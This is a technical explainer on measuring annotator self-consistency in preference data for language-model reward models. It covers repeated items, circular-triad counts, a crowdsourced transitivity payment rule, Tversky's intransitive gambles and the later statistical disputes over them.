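# Checking whether annotators agree with themselves: repeated items, transitivity tests and cross-method checks in preference data

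## What a self-consistency check measures

Preference data record which of two or more options, usually AI responses, someone judged better, or the scores that person gave them. Developers of language models collect a lot of this data because much of what they want from a model, such as a kind tone, a clear explanation or a decent poem, can't be tested by a computer program. The people who make the judgments are called annotators. Some projects replace them with a language-model judge, which is a language model instructed to score or compare responses.

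A self-consistency check compares an annotator's answers with each other and counts the contradictions. The annotator may answer the same question differently the second time, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision analysts developed these checks for interviews, where they could stop and ask about a contradiction, but most preference data now come from people no analyst ever meets.

### From comparisons to a reward model

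In an early application to language at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) showed labelers a passage of text with four candidate continuations or summaries and asked them to pick the best one. They used about 5,000 of these choices for style and 60,000 for summaries to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training raises that number for responses people chose and lowers it for those they passed over. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high numbers.

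*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Minimising this loss fits the Bradley-Terry model (1952), in which the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

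An annotator who ranks nine responses implicitly answers 36 comparisons and cannot produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles in ranking data is not evidence that the annotator is consistent. An answer scale with no midpoint forces an annotator who sees no difference to pick a side. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, contrasts an eight-point scale of this kind with a five-point scale that has "tie" in the middle. Most developers then reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

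### Agreement with others, agreement with oneself

Preference data have no answer key to check labels against. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists. Ziegler and colleagues said their own questions "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs were similar, as they were in many of their training pairs. When the researchers chose the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the people who wrote the instructions disagree that often, a labeler who disagrees with them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

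When there is no answer key, the usual substitute is agreement between annotators. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which is a reason not to treat the agreement rate as a measure of annotator quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found a similar rate of 72% between labelers, and excluding workers with lower agreement did not improve its reward model. Agreement rates also don't separate disagreements caused by different tastes from those that occur because one annotator would have answered differently a minute later.

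Intra-annotator agreement separates an annotator's own inconsistency from disagreement between annotators. It is the share of repeated items (questions shown twice to the same annotator) that get the same answer both times, sometimes corrected for chance. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. They also had 16 crowd workers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, only 7.5 points more often than two different workers agreed (66.7%). The labels were for offensive language, sentiment and points of grammar and logic, not preferences. The researchers had also picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both rates will be lower than on typical items.

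Self-agreement and agreement between people, even taken together, may not show why labels differ. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that high self-agreement with low agreement between people indicates a subjective question, and that low values of both indicate an ambiguous question or poor work. Their experiment did not confirm this. Two specialists classed the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes did not explain the agreement rates.

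### Five checks

The simplest check is the repeated item, which only requires showing an annotator the same item twice. An order swap repeats a pair with the positions exchanged to detect position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. A transitivity test requires choices between every pair in a set of three or more options. Preferences are transitive if an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The test counts circular triads, which are sets of three options where one annotator chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

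The consistency ratio comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which respondents state how many times better one option is than another. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. The ratio measures how far a table of such judgments departs from this arithmetic, relative to tables filled in at random. Method triangulation measures one preference in two or more ways and compares the results, for example by asking annotators to give each response a score out of ten and then to choose between the responses.

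*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adds two related checks for questions about values. One rewords the question while keeping its meaning. The other compares an annotator's answers to different questions that involve the same value.

### A conversation or a number in a file

In a facilitated elicitation, an analyst questions one respondent in person. Suppose the respondent would accept $300 for sure in place of a gamble, but fifteen minutes later gives an answer that implies the gamble is worth $450. The analyst points out the discrepancy and asks about it. The respondent may have misheard the odds, or the second time may have thought of a cost they had missed earlier. They can change either answer or keep both, and the interview ends with revised answers and some reasons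 for them. Because the analyst worked to make the revised answers consistent, their consistency is weak evidence about how reliable the first answers were.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, for a crowdsourced task of about half an hour. They compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response written with access to facts about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden, and took the same side on 51 (68%). The researchers kept the repeats out of the training data. They observed that "slightly better" choices had held up worse than "much better" ones, and tested their models only on the "much better" choices. Filtering the choices this way is sensible, but it doesn't explain why participants changed sides on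 the other 24 pairs.

Some projects lie in between. The InstructGPT team trained its labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so labelers could raise doubts, but only those they had noticed.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) suggests that discussion can help annotators catch errors. Experts who labelled texts for factual consistency reconciled their disagreements, and their agreement rose markedly. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had spotted an error that the other had missed. Crowd workers on the same kind of task agreed at close to chance level. The parallel with self-consistency in preference data is loose, because these disagreements were between people and about facts, whereas a judgement of taste may not involve a fact that someone could miss.

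### How often should a sensible person contradict themselves?

More often than one might guess. Let d be the difference in value between A and B to this annotator, and suppose that small random influences disturb each judgment. A standard model of the result is

P(A over B) = 1/(1+exp(−d)).

The curve is the Bradley-Terry curve, but d describes a single annotator, whereas the usual reward model gives each response one score for everybody. At d = 0, the annotator values the options equally and is equally likely to choose either. When d is close to zero, the annotator is nearly indifferent, so a small influence can change the answer.

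Write p for the chance of choosing A, and show the pair twice. The annotator chooses A both times with probability p × p, and B both times with probability (1−p) × (1−p). Expected agreement is therefore

p² + (1−p)².

| Difference in value, d | Chance of choosing A, p | Expected agreement on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 82% |

An annotator who picks A nine times in ten will contradict their earlier answer on almost one repeat in five. The check is poor at detecting weak preferences. An annotator who picks A six times in ten will agree with themselves on 52% of repeats, and it would take a very large number of repeats to distinguish that from the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

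Working backwards from a rate to a preference takes care. If every pair had the same p, the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would correspond to p = 0.8. But 68% also results if the participants were certain about 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the remaining 64%. The two cases differ in what a reward model could achieve. A perfect predictor would match 80% of the answers in the uniform case and only 68% in the mixed one. (The formula fits this study roughly at best. Its scale allowed ties, so a participant who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counted as having changed, and 75 pairs from ten people make for a wide margin of error.)

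Ghafouri and colleagues have a deeper objection to noise models of this kind, which treat all variation as noise around one value of d. They accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But an annotator whose answer depends on the wording or the order of presentation could also choose A 75% of the time, and these models cannot tell the two apart.

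### Memory

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the second answer is independent of the first, given p. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it breaks that assumption, which can only raise expected agreement. If a share m of repeats comes from memory, expected agreement becomes m + (1−m)(p² + (1−p)²). With m = 0.4, an annotator with no preference (p = 0.5) is expected to score 70%.

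Waiting longer before repeating an item gives annotators time to forget their first answer, but most of the papers reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues repeated items within the same session. Two of the papers varied the gap, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Fading memory would produce that result, but so would real changes of mind, which are also more likely over a longer gap. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) used longer gaps than most, with five weeks to ten months between one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, a task with "deliberately no answer key". No interval can rule out memory and also ensure that preferences stay the same, so a repeat rate means little unless the interval is reported with it.

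### Stable answers to the wrong question

Self-consistency checks measure reliability, which is the reproducibility of a measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes this from validity, which is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. It gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are reproducible but wrong.

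An annotator who always picks the response on the left will agree with themselves perfectly when items are repeated in the same order, but will contradict themselves on every pair when the order is swapped. Other errors can pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the project meant something else. That annotator can pass because their preferences are real and stable, even though they concern the wrong quality.

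Self-agreement also tends to be higher when the material is easy. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports over 99% self-agreement for a single annotator marking up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, measured on word sequences that recurred almost unchanged weeks or months later. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound and notes that a second annotator might not have made the same choices. Low self-agreement is more conclusive than high self-agreement, because if answers vary at random from one showing to the next, a reward model can learn little from them, however well the project chose its question.

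### Cycles that belong to nobody

Three raters rank three responses, and each ranking is perfectly transitive.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose Ana ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though no rater's do. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these nine votes gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair instead of the actual two-to-one split. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) cite the possibility of such cycles as their reason for abandoning single scores when ranking AI systems from many people's votes.

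Pooling can also hide a cycle. If Ben and Cleo are replaced by one rater who shares Ana's ranking and another who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the majority still ranks the items A, B, C. So neither the presence nor the absence of a cycle in pooled data is evidence about any one annotator's consistency. Testing individuals for transitivity requires data that records who gave each answer and includes enough overlapping pairs from each person.

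### What a contradiction might mean

If the file shows that one person gave two conflicting answers, one explanation is that the annotator carelessly answered without attending to the content. An annotator who does this on a fifth of showings, picking at random each time, chooses even an obvious winner with probability p = 0.9, which gives an expected agreement of 82%. An attentive annotator with d = 2.2 has the same expected agreement, so the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. The pattern across pairs might, since careless answers should lower agreement on easy pairs as well as hard ones.

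An attentive annotator may still give contradictory answers when two options seem almost equally good. If near-indifference is the cause, contradictions should be common on close pairs and rare when one option is clearly better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, agreement was 58.6% on "slightly better" choices and 73.9% on "much better" ones, which fits this pattern but rests on very few cases.

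The preference may also depend on how the question is asked. An annotator may think of one feature when scoring responses out of ten and another when choosing between them, so that d itself changes with the method. Each version of the question could then give stable answers that conflict with the other's. If p is 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under another, the annotator's two answers will match only 18% of the time. With independent noise around a single value of d, expected agreement cannot fall below 50%.

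## Counting cycles in one person's choices: from Kendall and Babington Smith to crowdsourced media tests

Annotators can contradict themselves without seeing any question twice. *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) introduced a way to measure this. One person compares every pair of options, always picking a winner, and the analyst counts the circular triads, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

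With n options there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triads, so twenty options already make 1,140. Fortunately the analyst doesn't have to inspect them one by one. If a_i is the number of comparisons that option i won, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n−1)(2n−1)/12 − ½ Σ a_i².

This holds because a triad without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, and a circular triad has none. An option with a_i wins beats both members of a_i(a_i−1)/2 pairs. Adding these up over all options gives the number of triads without a cycle, and subtracting that from the total number of triads gives d.

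### Five options by hand

Suppose an annotator compares five responses and answers as if ranking them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, except that they choose E over A.

| Response | Beats | Wins | Wins squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 9 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 9 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 4 |
| D | E | 1 | 1 |
| E | A | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 24, so d = 5×4×9/12 − 24/2 = 15 − 12 = 3. The three cycles are A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E.

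The coefficient of consistence puts this count, d, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of circular triads possible with n options. That maximum is (n³−n)/24 when n is odd and (n³−4n)/24 when n is even. With five options it is 5, so this annotator scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

That is a harsh score for one odd answer in ten. If the odd answer had been C over B instead, there would be no cycles, because all ten answers would fit the ranking A, C, B, D, E. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. One could instead count the fewest answers that would have to change for all ten to fit a single ranking, which is one in the original example.

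### What random answers produce

The three pairwise choices among three options have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles (one in each direction). An annotator who flips a coin for every choice therefore produces a cycle in one triad out of four on average. With five options, that is 2.5 of the ten triads. The example has three cycles, even though nine of its ten answers follow a single ranking.

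A coefficient of 0 doesn't mean random answering either. It means as many cycles as possible, which takes some effort. The average coefficient for a coin-flipper depends on the number of options:

| Options | Triads | Most possible cycles | Average cycles from coin flips | Average coefficient from coin flips | Chance that coin flips give no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
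| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 0.375 | 2% |

A coefficient of 0.5 is thus no better than chance with five options and somewhat better than chance with six. The last column comes from counting the possible tables of answers that contain no cycle. Harris and McShane credit Kendall and Babington Smith with the first such count and extend the method to larger numbers of cycles. The column shows that coin-flippers pass a test on three or four options so often that we can't learn much about an individual from it.

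Iida, who adapts the method to the analytic hierarchy process, notes that sensory testing still uses the 1940 version but that tied answers cause difficulties. The method also ignores how strong each preference is. If an annotator puts A ahead of B by 2 points, B ahead of C by 2, and A ahead of C by only 1, the scores are inconsistent because the first two imply a gap of 4 between A and C, but there is no cycle to count. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, formally separate the two problems by showing that strengths can have a cyclic component while the choices remain transitive. They describe the 1940 coefficient and its successors as mainly diagnostic, because they can detect departures from a ranking but don't recover the cyclic structure behind them.

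### What noise alone produces

Random answering is the wrong comparison for an annotator who is paying attention. The logistic model of noisy choice from the previous section gives a better one. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the annotator, so that neighbours are one unit of d apart (the unit is called a logit). The annotator then chooses A over B with probability 0.731, B over C with probability 0.731, and A over C with probability 0.881. There are two ways to produce a cycle:

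- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

Together they make 12.7%. The values behind these answers are perfectly transitive, yet about one triad in eight is circular, half the rate of a coin-flipper. The rate falls quickly as the options move apart:

| Gap between neighbours | Circular triads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
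| 0.5 | 20.8% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 2.8% |

An analyst who finds cycles in 13% of triads can't conclude from that alone that the annotator's preferences are cyclic or that the annotator was inattentive. The analyst needs to compare the rate with both baselines, and the second depends on how far apart the options are. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* mentions earlier research hypothesising that cycles are related to the distance between options, and tests the rival idea that particular options cause them.

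The two directions came out equally likely, as they do for any three values in this model. If an annotator's cycles keep running the same way, noise around fixed values is a poor explanation for them. Researchers have disputed whether anyone has such stable cycles since the psychologist Amos Tversky's experiments with gambles.

### Paying workers only if they are consistent

Chen, Wu, Chang and Lei made transitivity a condition of payment for online work in *A crowdsourceable QoE evaluation framework for multimedia content* (2009). QoE stands for quality of experience, meaning how good a call, song or video seems to the person using it. The researchers wanted to move QoE tests out of the laboratory, but they worried that unsupervised people would click at random and collect the money. The later articles *Quadrant of Euphoria*, by Chen, Chang and colleagues, and *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE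 Evaluation*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, give more detail, and the second includes more participants.

For each study the researchers made six versions of a recording, for instance by compressing a song to six different bitrates. A participant heard one version, held down the space bar to switch to another, and pressed an arrow key to say which sounded better. A run consisted of fifteen comparisons, one for each pair of versions, and people could do several runs. The software randomized the order of the pairs and which version the space bar played. The participants were part-time laboratory staff, workers on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), and members of a large internet community who received a virtual currency.

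Wu and colleagues scored each run by its transitivity satisfaction rate, which they define as the number of triplets satisfying transitivity divided by the number to which the rule may apply. This rate can't be the share of triads without a cycle. With six options, at most 8 of the 20 triads can be circular, so that share never drops below 0.6, but the runs the researchers considered untrustworthy clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

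The numbers do make sense if the software tests each chain of two choices. A triad without a cycle contains one chain (A over B, B over C), and it passes. A circular triad contains three chains, and they all fail. With T triads in total, the rate is then

(T − d)/(T + 2d),

which is 0.5 when a quarter of the triads are circular, as with coin flips. One cycle among the 20 triads lowers the rate to 0.86, two lower it to 0.75, and three to 0.65.

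Chen and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.8 because, as a rule of thumb, an attentive person can easily reach it. By the formula above, this allows one circular triad. Someone choosing at random would reach the cut-off on about 5% of runs, so there would be little to gain from random clicking.

Wu and colleagues later derived a cut-off of 0.75 from the data. They first labelled a run untrustworthy if it went against the overall ranking on any of the five most distinct pairs, or if its last two answers took less than about five seconds. They then looked for the cut-off that best separated these runs from the rest. At 0.75, the true-positive rate was 97% and the false-positive rate was 14%. Labelling people by their disagreement with the majority is reasonable when the question is whether a 32-kilobit song sounds worse than a 128-kilobit one, but it would make little sense for comparing poems,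 where a minority preference isn't a mistake.

### How many runs failed

The later article covers 388 people and 1,094 runs. The 0.75 cut-off excluded about 42% of the runs, with large differences between the studies:

| Study | Runs | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Song at six bitrates | 262 | 49% |
| Speech with lost data | 135 | 26% |
| Video in different formats | 300 | 27% |
| Video with lost data repaired in two ways | 397 | 54% |

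Nearly 70% of laboratory runs passed, compared with 54% of runs from the internet community and 46% from Mechanical Turk. The percentages count runs rather than people, and one person could pass one run and fail the next.

Some of the failures do look like carelessness. In two of the studies, Wu and colleagues compared runs that got an easy pair wrong with runs that didn't. Both groups started at a similar pace, but by the end the runs with errors took around 2 to 3 seconds per answer, against 5 to 10 seconds for the others. The two groups' transitivity rates also differed clearly.

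Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for failures on the repaired videos. Only about 35% of the crowd's runs passed, and the researchers concluded that the clips were hard to tell apart. Laboratory staff passed 69% of the time, which the researchers attributed to practice, since each had made 138 comparisons on average and each crowd participant only 26. Under the noise model, even an attentive person judging six options spaced half a logit apart would produce an average of 2.9 circular triads per run. This is more than either cut-off allows, so that person would often go unpaid under the payment rule.

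After the researchers removed the failed runs, the average transitivity rate was above 0.95 in all three groups. This is weak evidence of the quality of the remaining data, because they had removed every run with a low rate. The better evidence is that the three groups gave the recordings similar quality scores. The crowd was also much cheaper, at 1 cent per comparison on Mechanical Turk and 0.07 cents in the community, against 4.6 cents in the laboratory.

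Both articles argue that participants have no systematic way to cheat. Someone could pass by consistently choosing the worse version, but the easy pairs would expose them. Their argument is plausible for the recordings, because a participant had to listen to find out which version was which. It is much less plausible for written responses, where anyone can see at a glance which one is longer.

### Transitivity in place of repeated items

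Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed using transitivity tests instead of repeated items to measure whether annotators agree with themselves. Amidei argued that repeats take time and money, and that the longer session makes annotators more tired, distracted and careless. Triads can come from comparisons that a project collects anyway. The paper is theoretical and leaves evaluating the idea to future work.

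This saves work only if the project already compares three options with one another. Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. Completing a triad then takes a third response and two more judgments, while repeating an item takes one more judgment and no new text.

Triads also carry less information per choice than repeated pairs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing between a coin-flipper and the attentive annotator whose options are one logit apart, using a 5% significance test, an analyst needs roughly 65 separate triads, or about 200 choices. With repeated pairs from the same options, the analyst needs roughly 50 repeats, or about 100 choices including the first showings. Comparing every pair among six options narrows the gap, since 15 choices then yield 20 triads.

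The proposal is stronger on bias. A triad never shows the same pair twice, so the annotator can't remember an answer and give it again. If the software randomises the sides, an annotator who always picks the left response will produce cycles as often as one who chooses at random, whereas repeating a pair in its original order would not reveal the bias. But triads collected in one sitting can't detect change over time. For example, someone who ranks three responses A, B, C on Monday and C, B, A on Friday is transitive on both days.

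Amidei corrects for chance with the kappa coefficient,

K = (P(A) − P(E))/(1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of triads on which the annotator is transitive and P(E) is the share expected from random answers. When annotators must pick a winner, P(E) is 0.75, which Amidei considers too high for the measure to be suitable. When they may also answer "equal", 13 of the 27 possible combinations are transitive, so P(E) is 0.48.

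Allowing ties lowers the chance rate but creates other problems. The figure of 0.48 assumes that a random annotator answers "equal" a third of the time. One who answers at random but never picks "equal" is transitive on 75% of triads and gets K = 0.52. One who always answers "equal" gets K = 1. A careful annotator may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still see that A is better than C. These answers count as a failure even though they are sensible, since small differences can add up to a visible one.

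The same thing happens with forced choices if one applies the formula anyway:

| Annotator | Circular triads | K | Expected agreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the longer response | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Attentive, options one logit apart | 12.7% | 0.49 | 67% |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 0 | 50% |

The annotator who only looks at length gets the best score, twice that of the one who reads the responses. Repeated items have the same weakness, so neither check alone is a good basis for paying or excluding annotators, particularly since paying for consistency gives people a motive to adopt a simple rule.

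Amidei adds that the test assumes the annotator applies one fixed criterion throughout, such as grammaticality, and is less appropriate for broad criteria such as overall quality. An annotator might have good reasons to choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for tone. This restriction matters for AI preference data because a project that asks only which response is better has not told the annotator which reason should count.

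## Tversky's gambles: are an individual's cycles real or noise?

To find out whether anyone has stable cycles, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles for which he could predict a cycle in advance. Each gamble pays a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
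| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble on a card that gave the prize as a number and showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The prizes were easy to compare, but the chances were harder because the black parts for neighbouring gambles differed by only 15 degrees.

Tversky expected some people to choose as follows:

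1. Compare the chances of winning.
2. If they differ a lot, take the gamble with the better chance.
3. If they differ only a little, ignore the difference and take the bigger prize.

Neighbouring gambles differ only a little, so someone following this rule picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The difference between A and E is too large to ignore, so they pick E over A, which completes the cycle. This kind of rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because one attribute takes priority, like the first letter of a word in a dictionary, and a semiorder because differences below a threshold don't count.

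Labelling guidelines can contain the same rule. Suppose annotators must choose the more accurate response and consider style only when accuracy is about equal. Response A has no errors and plain prose, B has one small error and better prose, and C has two small errors and the best prose. An annotator who treats a difference of one small error, but not two, as "about equal" will follow the instructions and still choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

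### What the participants chose

Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and between A and E. To pass, a student had to prefer the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but prefer E to A. Eight students passed, whereas about three would have passed if all 18 had chosen at random.

The eight came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they chose four times between every pair, with decoy gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. This gave 20 choices per pair. The first participant's choices shift steadily as the gambles get further apart:

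| Gambles compared | Chose the bigger prize |
|---|---|
| Neighbours | 81% |
| Two steps apart | 65% |
| Three steps apart | 43% |
| A and E | 15% |

A fixed threshold would produce a sudden drop, so this participant's threshold may have varied, or small differences in chance may have had a small effect rather than none. Tversky proposed a more general model, the additive difference model, that covers the second possibility. In it, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage grows in proportion to the difference. If small differences count for less than that, some set of options will produce a cycle.

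The number of students who passed the screening test varied with the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave the test to 36 other students with three versions of the gambles. With the original version 13 passed, but only 6 passed when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. Five or six would have passed if they had chosen by flipping a coin.

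In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants (15 out of 36) and used their earlier answers to set the gaps between the applicants' scores. About 31% of triads were circular, and none of the students had noticed. When shown the record, one student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after Tversky explained it. An analyst running a facilitated elicitation would have had to ask which of these reactions to act on.

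### Weak stochastic transitivity

People often answer the same question differently, so Tversky used a definition of transitivity that allows for variation, called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they must choose A over C at least half the time. Noise around fixed values, as in the logistic model, can't break this rule, because the more valuable option is always more likely to be chosen. But the rule applies to a person's underlying probabilities, and 20 choices give only an estimate of those.

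Six of the eight participants' choice proportions broke the rule, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he reported five of the violations as statistically significant. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong reference distribution. The standard chi-square distribution doesn't apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities such as "at least half" and the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what it allows. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reported in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that only one violation remained significant with the correct distribution. They also found over 600 citations of Tversky's article from the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

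### A person who changes their mind

Regenwetter and colleagues had a more basic objection, which is that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if their preferences are transitive every day. Their example is a dissertation adviser whose student offers her two places to meet. She always picks the nearer one. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, so her order of preference is A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Overall, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which is the same cycle as in the three raters' majority vote. An annotator who cares most about a different quality in each session could produce the same pattern.

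Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a mixture model, in which each choice comes from some transitive order but the order can change from one choice to the next. The model implies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose each statement scores 1 if it is true of a given order and 0 if it is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is also above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum can't exceed 1. The probabilities are averages over orders, so they obey the same limit. Conversely, with forced choices among up to five options, if the probabilities satisfy every such inequality, some mixture of transitive orders fits them.

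The two conditions can disagree in either direction:

| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who changes buildings | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | 1.0 (passes) |
| A second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | 1.1 (fails) |
| Steady cycle with some slips | 90% | 90% | 10% | fails | 1.7 (fails) |

Failing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences either. A person with the fixed order A, B, C who makes mistakes 10% of the time on each of the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the third would produce the second adviser's numbers.

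Whether the cycle of Tversky's first participant looks real or like noise depends on the model. This person followed the predicted cycle (A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E, E over A) on 82 of 100 choices, and on at least 15 of 20 for each pair. Any fixed order would contradict at least one of these five choices. Even if the person made that choice half the time, they would make it 15 or more times out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so noise around a fixed order is an unlikely explanation. But a transitive order can agree with four of the five choices, so someone who switches between such orders could follow the cycle 80% of the time, and 82 out of 100 is well within chance of that.

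Regenwetter and colleagues reached the same conclusion about this participant with a formal test (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions outside the mixture model's limits, but the violation was significant for only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who again chose 20 times per pair, using Tversky's gambles with modern prizes and two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests, both from the same student, were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

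They estimated that their test would detect 76.6% of violations, based on 1,000 alternatives drawn at random from outside the model's limits. That average doesn't measure how well the test detects mild cycles, which lie close to the limits.

### What proportions hide

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that Tversky's evidence was weak but objected to the new test. Suppose a person answers all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is circular, yet the proportions for A over B, B over C and A over C are 66%, 66% and 34%, which are almost the same as the adviser's and satisfy the triangle inequality. To detect the cycles, an analyst has to look at which answers were given in the same round, and the surviving records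 of Tversky's experiment don't show this.

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model. Within one round, the person has a fixed set of true preferences, which may or may not be transitive, and answers each question wrongly with some probability e below one half. Showing a question twice in the round makes it possible to estimate e, because the two answers differ with probability

2e(1 − e).

If they differ 18% of the time, e is 0.1. A transitive person with this error rate on all three questions would produce a cycle in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of rounds, so only a rate clearly above 9% would suggest true cycles.

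Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 students made less similar choices in rounds that were further apart, which would be unlikely if each choice were a fresh draw from the same mixture. Defenders of the mixture model replied that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and that their results failed to replicate on the two-thirds of the data he had left out. Birnbaum rejected both criticisms.

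One student's choices illustrate the disagreement. Among four of the five gambles, this student chose the bigger prize 80% to 90% of the time between neighbouring gambles but only 20% of the time between the two at the ends, as Tversky would have predicted. The full cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds, while independent draws from transitive orders would produce it in at most 32% of rounds, or about six. But the student passed the triangle test (p = 0.09), and Birnbaum cautioned that such a pattern could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles.

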